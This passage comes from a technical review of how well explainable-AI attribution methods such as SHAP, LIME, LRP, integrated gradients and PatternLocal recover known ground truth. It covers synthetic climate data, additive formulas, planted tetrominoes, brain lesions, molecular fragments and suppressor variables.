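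The best result, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, came from a composite of two LRP rules. It uses the basic rule, which preserves the signs, in the fully connected layers and α1β0, which gives smooth maps, in the convolutional layers. Across many images, the composite rule again had the highest correlations and α1β0 the lowest.

However, the ground truth is less reliable than in the artificial climate. A pixel counts as +1 only because its neighbours form a square, so its contribution does not really depend on that pixel alone. The network also learned only which shape was larger, not by how much. It could classify nearly every image correctly while relying more on the corners of the squares than on their sides, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score lower. The composite rule may have scored better because its attributions are smooth, since the assumed ground truth is constant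 across each frame.

### Methods that depend on the baseline

Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that every output stayed the same. This is like switching from kelvin to degrees Celsius. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Deep SHAP, PatternAttribution and the gradient gave the same maps as before or similar ones, and so did a version of LRP that divides relevance evenly among the inputs in the first layers. Gradient × input, the other LRP rules and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigned nothing to the body of the frames, because they multiply by the input value, which was now zero.

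Moving the baseline to −1 along with the background fixes this problem for integrated gradients. The path from baseline to input then passes through the same network states as before, so the attributions are identical to the original ones. Gradient × input and most LRP rules have no adjustable baseline, so their users accept a baseline of zero, often without knowing it.

*Carefully choose the baseline* shows how much this choice can affect a scientific conclusion. A small network learned to estimate the global mean temperature, averaged over 80 climate simulations, from one simulation's temperature map for the same year. For a map of 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C. Integrated gradients gave four different accounts of this prediction:

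| Baseline map | Prediction for baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mainly 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

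Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline. Here nobody knows the true contributions, so the example cannot show which method is right.

### Additive explanations of additive models

LIME and SHAP explain an output as a sum of contributions, so one might expect them to do well on models that are sums. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested this on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Some terms, such as log(x₁x₄), contained several inputs, so an explanation with one number per input could not match them directly. For these terms, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the numbers for the inputs involved and compared the total with the term's true contribution.

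The comparison also included three methods besides LIME and SHAP. SHAPR estimates Shapley values with conditional removal, MAPLE fits a linear model to cases that a set of decision trees treats as similar, and partial dependence (PDP) averages the output over the other inputs. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. Some methods failed because they ran out of computing resources, and others because they altered the inputs to values for which the formula was undefined. The errors in the explanations grew with the number of inputs and of interactions between them. LIME appeared to improve with more inputs only because it had produced no explanations for the harder formulas.

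Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit smooth curves, and others were sums of small neural networks. The errors below are cosine distances, where 0 means that the explanation has the right proportions, 1 that it is unrelated to the truth and 2 that it is exactly opposite:

| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
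|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| Credit | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

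In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer conclude, with some qualifications, that the explainers do not explain these predictors well.

SHAP's tiny errors are expected and show only that the calculation works. With marginal removal, the Shapley value of an input to an additive function is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of Cᵢ over the data, and Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before the comparison. SHAPR's larger errors, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, are not necessarily mistakes. SHAPR uses conditional removal, which spreads credit among correlated inputs, and the neighbourhood characteristics that the models use to predict house prices are usually correlated.

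LIME's failure needs a different explanation, and part of it may be how Carmichael and Scheirer convert LIME's coefficients into contributions. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, for additive functions, LIME treats each input separately and gives nothing to an input that the function ignores. But LIME's coefficients are slopes, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each slope by the input's value to get a contribution. For C(x) = x − x² at x = 0.8, the contribution relative to zero is 0.16, but the slope is −0.6, so the product is −0.48, which has the wrong sign. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also distinguishes the height of a function, which SHAP measures, from its slope. Anyone who reads LIME's coefficients as contributions makes a similar mistake.

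Such errors can hide the effects an auditor most needs to see. One network predicted house prices in Boston partly from a variable based on the share of Black residents. SHAP recovered this variable's effect with a normalised error of 0.129, compared with 1.68 for SHAPR and 3.04 for LIME. MAPLE missed the effect altogether, with an error of 3.59. PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several contributions the wrong sign in their worst explanations of a GAM for the same data.

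Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their tests can expose a bad method but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models.

### When the network is not the function

In the 2,000 formulas, the model is the known function. In the artificial climate, the true contributions are those of the function F, but the methods explain a network that only approximates F. A low score there may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and the network has learned something other than F. According to the DFKI review, the central assumption of such tests is that accurate predictions imply the intended reasoning. The review also repeats a recommendation to score only cases the model classifies correctly and confidently.

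Mamalakis and colleagues answer the objection by using very large training sets, so that the network fits F almost perfectly, but they concede that some difference always remains. Their linear regression shows how much such a difference can matter. Gradient × input explains a linear model exactly, so its low average correlation with the true contributions, about 0.55, came entirely from the regression's failure to match F. The network fits F far better, but some of the gap between its correlation of 0.8 and a perfect 1 may have the same cause.

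A near-perfect fit does not guarantee the right contributions. If two neighbouring grid points always had the same temperature, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ would give the same output on every map but different contributions. Real neighbouring temperatures are correlated, though not identical, so a network can move some of the contribution from one point to the other with little loss of accuracy. A close fit constrains slopes even less, because adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1.

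In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in practice. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow, and it reached an R² of 0.9999. They then calculated the correct sensitivities and attributions from the equations alone. The network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from these references where its forecasts were best. The gradient gives the network's exact slopes, so any errors in the slopes come from what the network learned. This is a single system with three variables, but it shows that a high R² does not justify judging explanations of a network against the intended function.

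*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by setting the weights of its test networks by hand instead of training them, which guarantees their behaviour. However, it acknowledges that methods may perform differently on networks in real use.

Another approach is to take the ground truth from the trained network itself. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026) do this in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They alter one component of the input and subtract the new output from the old one, as occlusion does.

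This difference is well defined even if the network has learned the wrong function. The data consist of bird silhouettes, time series that trace the outlines of those birds, and tables with three numbers per case. For the birds, a component is a part such as the beak or the tail, and the alteration removes it. The framework generates its data so that inputs with a missing part are not unlike those the network was trained on. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89 for the silhouette classifier, only 0.63 for the time series classifier, and 0.98 for the table classifier.

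The scores below measure the overlap between an explanation and the measured importance, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (Shapley values for time series, two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
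| LORE (local rules) | – | – | 0.78 |

No method did well on the silhouettes. LIME and Kernel SHAP separated the bird from the background because they first divide the image into regions, but they did not assign the right importance to the bird's parts. Kernel SHAP probably did so badly on the time series because of its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. The answer key has the same weakness as occlusion, because it counts two parts as unimportant when either one alone is enough for the network to recognise a bird.

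For the tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a number by one step of 0.01 instead of removing it. The output then changes by very nearly 0.01 times the gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.98 was almost guaranteed. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME used a reference value of zero, so they measured the effect of a different change. The class depends on whether 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) exceeds 0.6. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.875. Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by less than 0.0001, while setting x₁ to zero reduces it to 0.375 and changes the class.

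*InstaSHAP* calls these gradient-like tests ill-posed for SHAP, and the same objection applies to the other methods that measure a change from a distant baseline. In the artificial climate, where the answer key consisted of contributions, the gradient had a correlation of about 0 with the truth, but it nearly matched an answer key made of slopes. The tabular task also cannot show whether a method loses signs, because all three terms of the formula increase with their inputs.

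## How do they perform when only the informative features are known?

Scientists rarely have a formula for the classes they study, but they can create data in which they know which features are informative. They take realistic data, such as scans of healthy brains, and insert a pattern that determines the class. They then train a network on the result, check that it classifies new cases accurately, and apply the explanation methods to it. They can measure how much of the attribution falls on the pattern, but without a formula they cannot check whether each feature receives the right amount.

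### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. In three of their four tasks they add the shape to a background:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

The number α sets how strongly the shape stands out. In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The multiplicative task uses the same shapes in the same places, but the shape scales the background there instead of adding to it. In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the shapes are both brighter or both darker, so neither shape alone reveals the class.

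Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent, smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and grey photographs from the ImageNet collection. That makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. For every dataset, Clark and colleagues chose a value of α at which the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy. The table gives α, followed by the accuracy of a fully connected network and of a convolutional one, in percent:

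| Task | White noise | Correlated noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03: 87.9, 90.1 | 0.02: 100.0, 99.9 | 0.1: 86.2, 93.9 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64: 85.8, 100.0 | 0.04: 89.2, 98.5 | 0.3: 91.2, 91.3 |
| Moving | 0.575: 88.9, 100.0 | 0.375: 99.5, 100.0 | 0.6: 92.0, 99.9 |
| XOR | 0.1: 99.9, 100.0 | 0.1: 100.0, 100.0 | 0.2: 99.9, 100.0 |

A logistic regression, which can solve only the linear task, reached 89.7%, 100.0% and 87.5% on the three backgrounds.

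Clark and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods, including LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP. They also scored four maps that ignore the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the output of two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which highlight places where the brightness changes abruptly. They used three scores, all of which ignore the sign of an attribution:

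- Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie in the pattern, where k is the number of pixels in the pattern.
- Importance mass accuracy is the importance inside the pattern divided by the total importance.
- The earth mover's score treats the attribution as a pile of earth. It is 1 minus the average distance the earth would have to travel to cover the pattern evenly, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image.

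These scores can disagree. Suppose a pattern covers 10 of 100 pixels and an explanation places all its importance on four of those 10. The explanation's importance mass accuracy is a perfect 1, but its precision is about 0.4. A map that gives every pixel the same importance has an importance mass accuracy of 0.1, because the pattern covers a tenth of the image.

No method was best across the tasks, and every method's scores varied widely. *XAI-TRIS* shows the scores as box plots, without a table of averages. PatternAttribution and the related PatternNet did well on the linear and XOR tasks, where the shapes stay in place, but worse when the shapes moved. LIME failed to produce meaningful maps for these images, although it did better on an 8 × 8-pixel version.

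The Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on the moving and XOR tasks with correlated noise, partly because a sharp shape stands out against smooth noise. But the filter produces the same map whatever the network computes, so its map cannot be a faithful explanation. A high score therefore shows that a map highlights the informative features, but not that it explains the network faithfully.

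Most methods also scored worse on correlated noise than on white noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to background pixels that help a network cancel the noise covering the shape. But the shapes were also usually fainter on the correlated backgrounds. In the multiplicative task, α fell from 0.64 to 0.04, and only the XOR task kept the same value. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) separated the two effects by keeping α at 0.2 in a small version of the XOR task while gradually replacing white noise with correlated noise. The correlations alone made every tested method worse except the paper's own, PatternLocal.

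PatternLocal starts with a linear surrogate, as LIME does. It then measures how strongly each input varies with the surrogate's output across similar training cases, so it assigns little importance to an input that only cancels noise. On the full-size images, it clearly beat the other explanation methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks, but with moving shapes on correlated noise it did no better than the edge filters.

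### Lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, used the same design with more realistic data. Their backgrounds are slices from brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Into each slice they inserted three to five artificial lesions, which resemble the bright spots that appear in ageing brains. All the lesions in a slice are either round or irregular, and the network has to tell which. The criterion is compactness:

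compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1. Round lesions have a compactness above 0.8, and irregular ones below 0.4. The distinction has no medical meaning, but it gives the network a pattern to find in both classes, whereas a class of healthy brains would have none.

The networks used VGG-16, a standard convolutional design. Oliveira and colleagues first trained them either on photographs or to distinguish women's brain scans from men's, then retrained some or all of the layers on the lesions. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy except those with the fewest retrained layers. The explanations were scored by precision on 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly. Even on these slices, heat maps ranged from very good to very poor. Networks first trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on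 brain scans scored better with every explanation method.

Gjølbye and colleagues provide exact figures for a smaller version of these images and a convolutional network with more than 90% accuracy. The table below converts their errors into the share of importance on the lesions. The distance is the one in the earth mover's score, so lower is better. The last two columns count only the strongest values, those above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1:

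| Method | Share on lesions, whole map | Distance, whole map | Share on lesions, strongest values | Distance, strongest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11% | 0.101 | 46% | 0.166 |
| Gradient SHAP | 10% | 0.102 | 45% | 0.158 |
| DeepLIFT | 10% | 0.103 | 43% | 0.171 |
| Gradient | 7% | 0.124 | 20% | 0.171 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7% | 0.124 | 20% | 0.167 |
| Sobel filter | 5% | 0.137 | 0% | 0.276 |
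| Laplace filter | 4% | 0.131 | 0% | 0.185 |
| PatternLocal | 3% | 0.166 | 17% | 0.102 |
| LIME | 3% | 0.171 | 2% | 0.196 |

Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients, and guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The best method placed only about a tenth of its importance on the lesions. The edge filters, which worked very well with tetrominoes, put none of their strongest values on the lesions because the lesions have soft outlines.

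Gjølbye and colleagues consider the strongest values a more realistic test, since people often look only at the most important regions. PatternLocal then has the smallest distance, but integrated gradients still have the largest share on the lesions. That share varies widely between slices, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. PatternLocal leads in one column of four, which does not support the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PatternLocal and LIME, because here they assigned importance to whole patches of the image, which cannot follow the outline of a lesion.

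The scores are also too optimistic because Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings of the adjustable methods by minimising the distance to the known patterns on a separate set of images. A doctor with real scans can't tune a method this way because the true patterns aren't known.

### A low score may be a correct reading of the network

The main objection to the planted-signal design is that a network can classify correctly without using the whole pattern. Since all the lesions in a slice have the same type, one is enough to determine the class. If the network relies on one of four equally large lesions, a perfect explanation has a precision of only about 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues report that the heat maps generally missed some of the lesions, which could happen because the explanation method is poor or because the network relies on only one lesion.

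Clark and colleagues acknowledge the problem and include importance mass accuracy because it doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out part of the pattern. This metric doesn't help when a network uses the absence of a pattern. In the linear task, a network could look only at the top left corner and choose one class if it finds a T there and the other if it doesn't. Its evidence for an image with an L is then the empty corner. Clark and colleagues therefore count both positions where a pattern can appear as important in every image of the linear and multiplicative tasks.

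This solution cannot be used for moving shapes. A network that searches only for a T would recognise an L image by finding no T anywhere. A correct attribution might then cover the whole image, but the answer key marks only the L, so all three scores for that attribution would be low.

A network may also use pixels outside the pattern to cancel noise. An explanation that reports this is faithful, but the benchmark counts it as an error because Clark and colleagues consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend this requirement as necessary for uses such as scientific discovery. However, the requirement concerns the phenomenon being studied, and a faithful explanation of the network may violate it.

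Researchers can find out which parts of a pattern a network uses by changing the pattern and watching the output. Simulated DNA provides a simple example. Suppose a researcher inserts two protein binding sites, A and B, into random sequences to create one class and leaves the other class without either. Networks with three different rules could all classify these sequences perfectly. She can tell them apart by replacing the sites with random letters:

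| Network's rule | A replaced | B replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is present | Class changes | No change | Class changes |
| A and B are both present | Class changes | Class changes | Class changes |
| A or B is present | No change | No change | Class changes |

The answer key marks both sites in every case. An explanation that gives all the importance to A has a precision of about 0.5 for each network if the sites are equally long. It is correct for the network that checks only A but wrong for the network that requires both. Replacing one site at a time is enough to distinguish the three rules. Replacing both confirms that the third network uses the sites at all, because a network that ignored them would also show no change after a single replacement.

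To test whether a network relies on the absence of a pattern, she adds the pattern. If adding a T to an image that contains an L changes the predicted class to T, the network was relying at least partly on the absence of a T.

Binding sites in DNA are short enough to occur by chance. If all four letters are equally common, a given six-letter site has a 1 in 4,096 probability of appearing at each of the 195 possible positions in a 200-letter sequence, so nearly 5% of sequences will contain a copy that nobody planted. A network may correctly respond to such a copy, but an answer key that lists only the planted sites would count the resulting attribution as a mistake.

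Planted data suit these tests because the researchers have the original background. They can compare a brain slice with the same slice before they added a lesion, so they don't need to invent a replacement for the missing part. But neither *XAI-TRIS* nor the two lesion studies report such a test, so their results can't show how much of a low score is due to the explanation and how much to the network. Scoring only correctly classified images doesn't solve this, since all three networks in the DNA example are always correct.

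### Molecules with a known fragment

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), a chemistry benchmark, did include an intervention. It labelled 50,000 real, drug-like molecules from the ChEMBL database by rules about their structure. The rule determines which atoms matter, although nothing was inserted into the molecules. Labels from laboratory measurements would be less suitable. For example, the labels in MUTAG, an older dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, may depend on more than the fragments that chemists know about.

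The classifiers have seven tasks. Three are to determine whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). Two concern larger fragments: indole (two fused rings) and a list of 480 patterns called PAINS, which cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms. The classifiers are graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms linked by bonds and repeatedly pass information between bonded atoms.

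Proszewska and colleagues scored 16 explanation methods in two ways. For molecules that contain the pattern, they used the AUC, here the chance that a random atom in the pattern ranks above a random atom outside it. For molecules without the pattern, they assumed that no atom should stand out. The explanation gets 1 if it contains no outliers by a standard statistical rule and 0 if it contains any. A map that gives every atom the same importance would score 1 on molecules without the pattern but only 0.5 on those with it, so a method has to do well on both. The table shows averages over the tasks for the most accurate type of network:

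| Method | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution (another version of the gradient) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer (statistical model of the atoms' effects) | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX (search for influential groups of atoms) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
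| GNNExplainer (learned mask over the molecule) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| FastDnX (surrogate network) | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Gradient-based methods were good at locating a pattern but often highlighted atoms when there was no pattern. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX had the opposite strengths. Scores can also depend on whether a method rates atoms or bonds. In molecules without the pattern, Deconvolution scored 0.79 for atoms but only 0.38 for bonds.

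To test whether the networks really used the patterns, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the atoms in each pattern with carbon and kept the original labels. If a network depends on those atoms, it should now miss the pattern, and its F1 score should collapse:

| Task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Phosphorus | 99.91 | 0.86 |
| Halogens | 99.97 | 0.18 |
| Indole | 99.33 | 8.55 |
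| PAINS | 94.02 | 39.63 |

For the single atoms, the networks clearly relied on the atom itself. Phosphorus in drug-like molecules often has oxygen atoms attached, which a network could have learned to detect instead, but these were hardly ever enough to produce the same classification once the phosphorus was removed. An explanation that doesn't highlight the phosphorus is therefore wrong.

Eight of the nine atoms in indole's two rings are already carbon, so the replacement changes only the nitrogen. The drop to 8.55 therefore shows that the network needs the nitrogen, but not that it uses the other eight atoms marked in the answer key. The network must use some of the nitrogen's surroundings, since many other molecules contain nitrogen, but a method that highlights only part of the fragment may be correct.

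For PAINS, the networks still had an F1 score of 39.63 after the replacement, so they recognised many of the altered molecules. They may have used other parts of those molecules, or the carbon atoms that the replacement left unchanged. Low explanation scores on this task are therefore hard to interpret.

Proszewska and colleagues did not run the replacement test on the two ring tasks, where the explanation methods had the most trouble. For large rings, the network itself may have caused some of that trouble. Its F1 score was 93%, averaged across classes by size, but only 5.68% of the molecules have a large ring, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 92%. When both classes count equally, the network's score falls to 70%. Limiting the evaluation to correct predictions changed the explanation scores for this task by at most 0.06, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that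 the network measured the ring.

Explanation scores also rose with the networks' performance on some tasks. Across network types, the correlation was 0.93 for counting rings but 0.05 for detecting boron. Oliveira and colleagues likewise found that more accurate networks had better explanation scores. We would expect this if some low scores are due to networks that have not fully learned the pattern.

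Proszewska and colleagues explain the low scores of gradient methods on molecules without a pattern by noting that the network's output is more sensitive to some atoms than to others, even when none of them is relevant. If so, the gradient correctly reflects the network's behavior, and the ground truth is based on the false assumption that all the atoms have equal influence. Replacing atoms in molecules that contain the pattern cannot show whether this explanation is right. A better test would be to change one atom at a time in the molecules without a pattern and see whether the effects are equal.

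### Does any ranking hold across the sciences?

No ranking of methods holds across these benchmarks. On brain scans, integrated gradients placed more importance on the lesions than the plain gradient or guided backpropagation did. On molecules with a pattern, the three methods performed almost equally, and on molecules without one, integrated gradients did worst. The Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method on some tetromino tasks but failed on the lesions. The ranking can change even within one dataset, as it did when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the strongest values.

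The results of tests with a known function don't carry over either. The plain gradient did badly in the artificial climate but reached an AUC of 0.85 on molecules, where it only has to be larger at the atoms in the pattern than elsewhere. *XAI-TRIS* and the lesion studies ignore signs, so getting them wrong doesn't lower a method's score.

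## Why do explanations credit inputs that carry no information about the class?

An input that carries no information about the class can still help a network classify. Suppose a network detects epileptic seizures from two sensors on the scalp. The first sits over the region where the seizures start and records seizure activity mixed with interference. The second sits elsewhere and records only interference, much of which also appears in the first signal. The network subtracts some of the second signal from the first, which removes part of the interference and makes its classifications more accurate. Gjølbye and colleagues use an example like this to introduce suppressors, which are inputs that are independent of the class but help a model cancel noise in another input.

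Unlike a suppressor, the scanner model in the hip-fracture study was correlated with fractures. Haufe and colleagues consider suppressors common in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a network can assess a patient's blood pressure better if age is also an input. Lighting may be a suppressor in photographs.

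### Two inputs, one of them uninformative

Let the class y be +1 or −1, each half of the time, and let the two inputs be

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The example goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Wilming and colleagues worked out the explanations that the common methods produce for it.

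A classifier that subtracts b times the second input from the first is left with

x₁ − b × x₂ = y + (η₁ − b × η₂)

The noise in the brackets has variance s₁² − 2b × c × s₁s₂ + b² × s₂². This is smallest when b = c × s₁/s₂, where it equals s₁²(1 − c²), so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c × s₁/s₂). No other classifier, however complicated, does better on these data.

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, b is 1.01. The weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, are (0.70, −0.71), so the uninformative input x₂ has the slightly larger weight in magnitude. Subtracting bx₂ from x₁ lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%. A classifier that used x₂ alone would be right half the time.

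The size of a weight depends on the units of its input, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.70 means little. But choosing only the highest-ranked inputs can still select the suppressor. With another set of values from Wilming and colleagues (s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8), the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the other input.

### What the methods report

Take the input (2, 1), for which the classifier's output is 0.69, and a baseline of (0, 0). The first three rows of the table explain this one output, and the last two concern the whole dataset:

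| Method | What it measures here | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME, up to a constant factor | The weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients; occlusion; LRP; SHAP with marginal removal | The weight times the input | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP with conditional removal | Average gain from learning the input's value | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Deletion test | Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
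| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the input is shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |

Every method assigns some importance to x₂. The deletion test does so because the classifier's accuracy falls back to 87% without x₂. Shuffling x₂ lowers the accuracy further, to 81%, because the classifier then subtracts unrelated noise. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would switch the class, also involve x₂. For the input (2, 1), they would lower x₁ by 0.49 and raise x₂ by 0.49.

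This breaks the rule, already used in *XAI-TRIS*, that an important input must be associated with the class. Haufe and colleagues call it the statistical association property:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The property requires any feature that a method credits to be associated with the class, but a method may ignore a feature that is associated. The methods shown to violate the property are the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, LIME, both forms of SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence, counterfactual explanations and the deletion test. A simpler model does not help, since the classifier here has only two weights and additive models have the same problem.

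Some methods give x₂ zero importance. One is the M-plot, which shows the average output among cases that share a value of the chosen input. The best classifier removes everything in x₁ that varies with x₂, so its average output is the same for every value of x₂. FIRM measures how much this average varies, so it also gives zero. SHAP with conditional removal uses the same averages, but it also measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known. Because x₂ helps the classifier in that case, SHAP credits it.

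Shapley values depend on the payoff. If the payoff is the R² of a linear model refitted to each set of inputs, adding x₂ to x₁ raises it from 0.56 to 0.78. The Shapley value of x₂ is half of this gain, or 0.11. Wilming and colleagues show that the Shapley value of x₂ is zero if the original classifier's weights are kept and R² is divided according to each input's own correlation with the class.

### Activation patterns

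The 2014 paper proposed a remedy for linear models, the activation pattern. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which gives the covariance between each input and the model's output f:

aⱼ = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) × wₖ = Cov(xⱼ, f)

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the class and 0.8 from the noise), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506:

x₁: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

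x₂: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The weights describe how to extract the class from the inputs, while the pattern describes how the extracted signal appears in each input. Neuroscientists often want the pattern. For instance, *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* studies brain signals recorded from the scalp and computes patterns because an electrode's weight may reflect either its importance for the task or noise to be filtered out.

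Patterns are also easy to misread. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses them to determine which areas of the brain contributed to a classifier's decisions. An area that the classifier used only to cancel noise would contribute to those decisions but have a pattern value of zero. Conversely, suppose a third sensor records y plus its own independent noise, and the classifier ignores it. The sensor's covariance with the output is 0.70, so the pattern gives it considerable importance even though its weight is zero.

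Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the remedy on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class changes the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor that is independent of the class changes those in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor's effect from the upper left.

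When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, activation patterns and FIRM ranked the pixels almost perfectly. So did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to multilayer networks. LIME and permutation importance reached an AUC of only about 0.6. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, more importance than the lower left corner, which contains signal and no distractor.

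The benchmark's ground truth favours the top-scoring methods because it marks exactly the pixels associated with the class. As the paper points out, the covariance between each pixel and the class is enough for an optimal score, and it can be calculated without a classifier. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for a single image also closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and hardly resembled the image. The paper concludes that the statistics of the training data seem to dominate these maps.

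### PatternLocal

In a non-linear network, the useful inputs can change from case to case, so one pattern for the whole dataset is not enough. PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, calculates a separate pattern around each input. It relates each input to the output ỹ of a linear surrogate with weights w:

ỹ = Σₖ wₖxₖ

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The covariance and the variance give more weight to training cases near the input being explained, and the constant λ keeps the result stable when few cases are nearby. The formula uses the surrogate's output instead of the true class because an explanation computed from the true class would describe the task rather than the network.

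An example with three inputs shows the effect. Let p, q and d be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1:

x₁ = p + d

x₂ = q − d

x₃ = d

The class is the sign of p × q, and a network can recover it exactly by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ is a suppressor. The gradient of this product is (q, p, p − q), so x₃ gets zero weight only when p = q. With p = 2 and q = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), which ranks x₃ above x₁. PatternLocal turns these weights into values proportional to (0.5, 2, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

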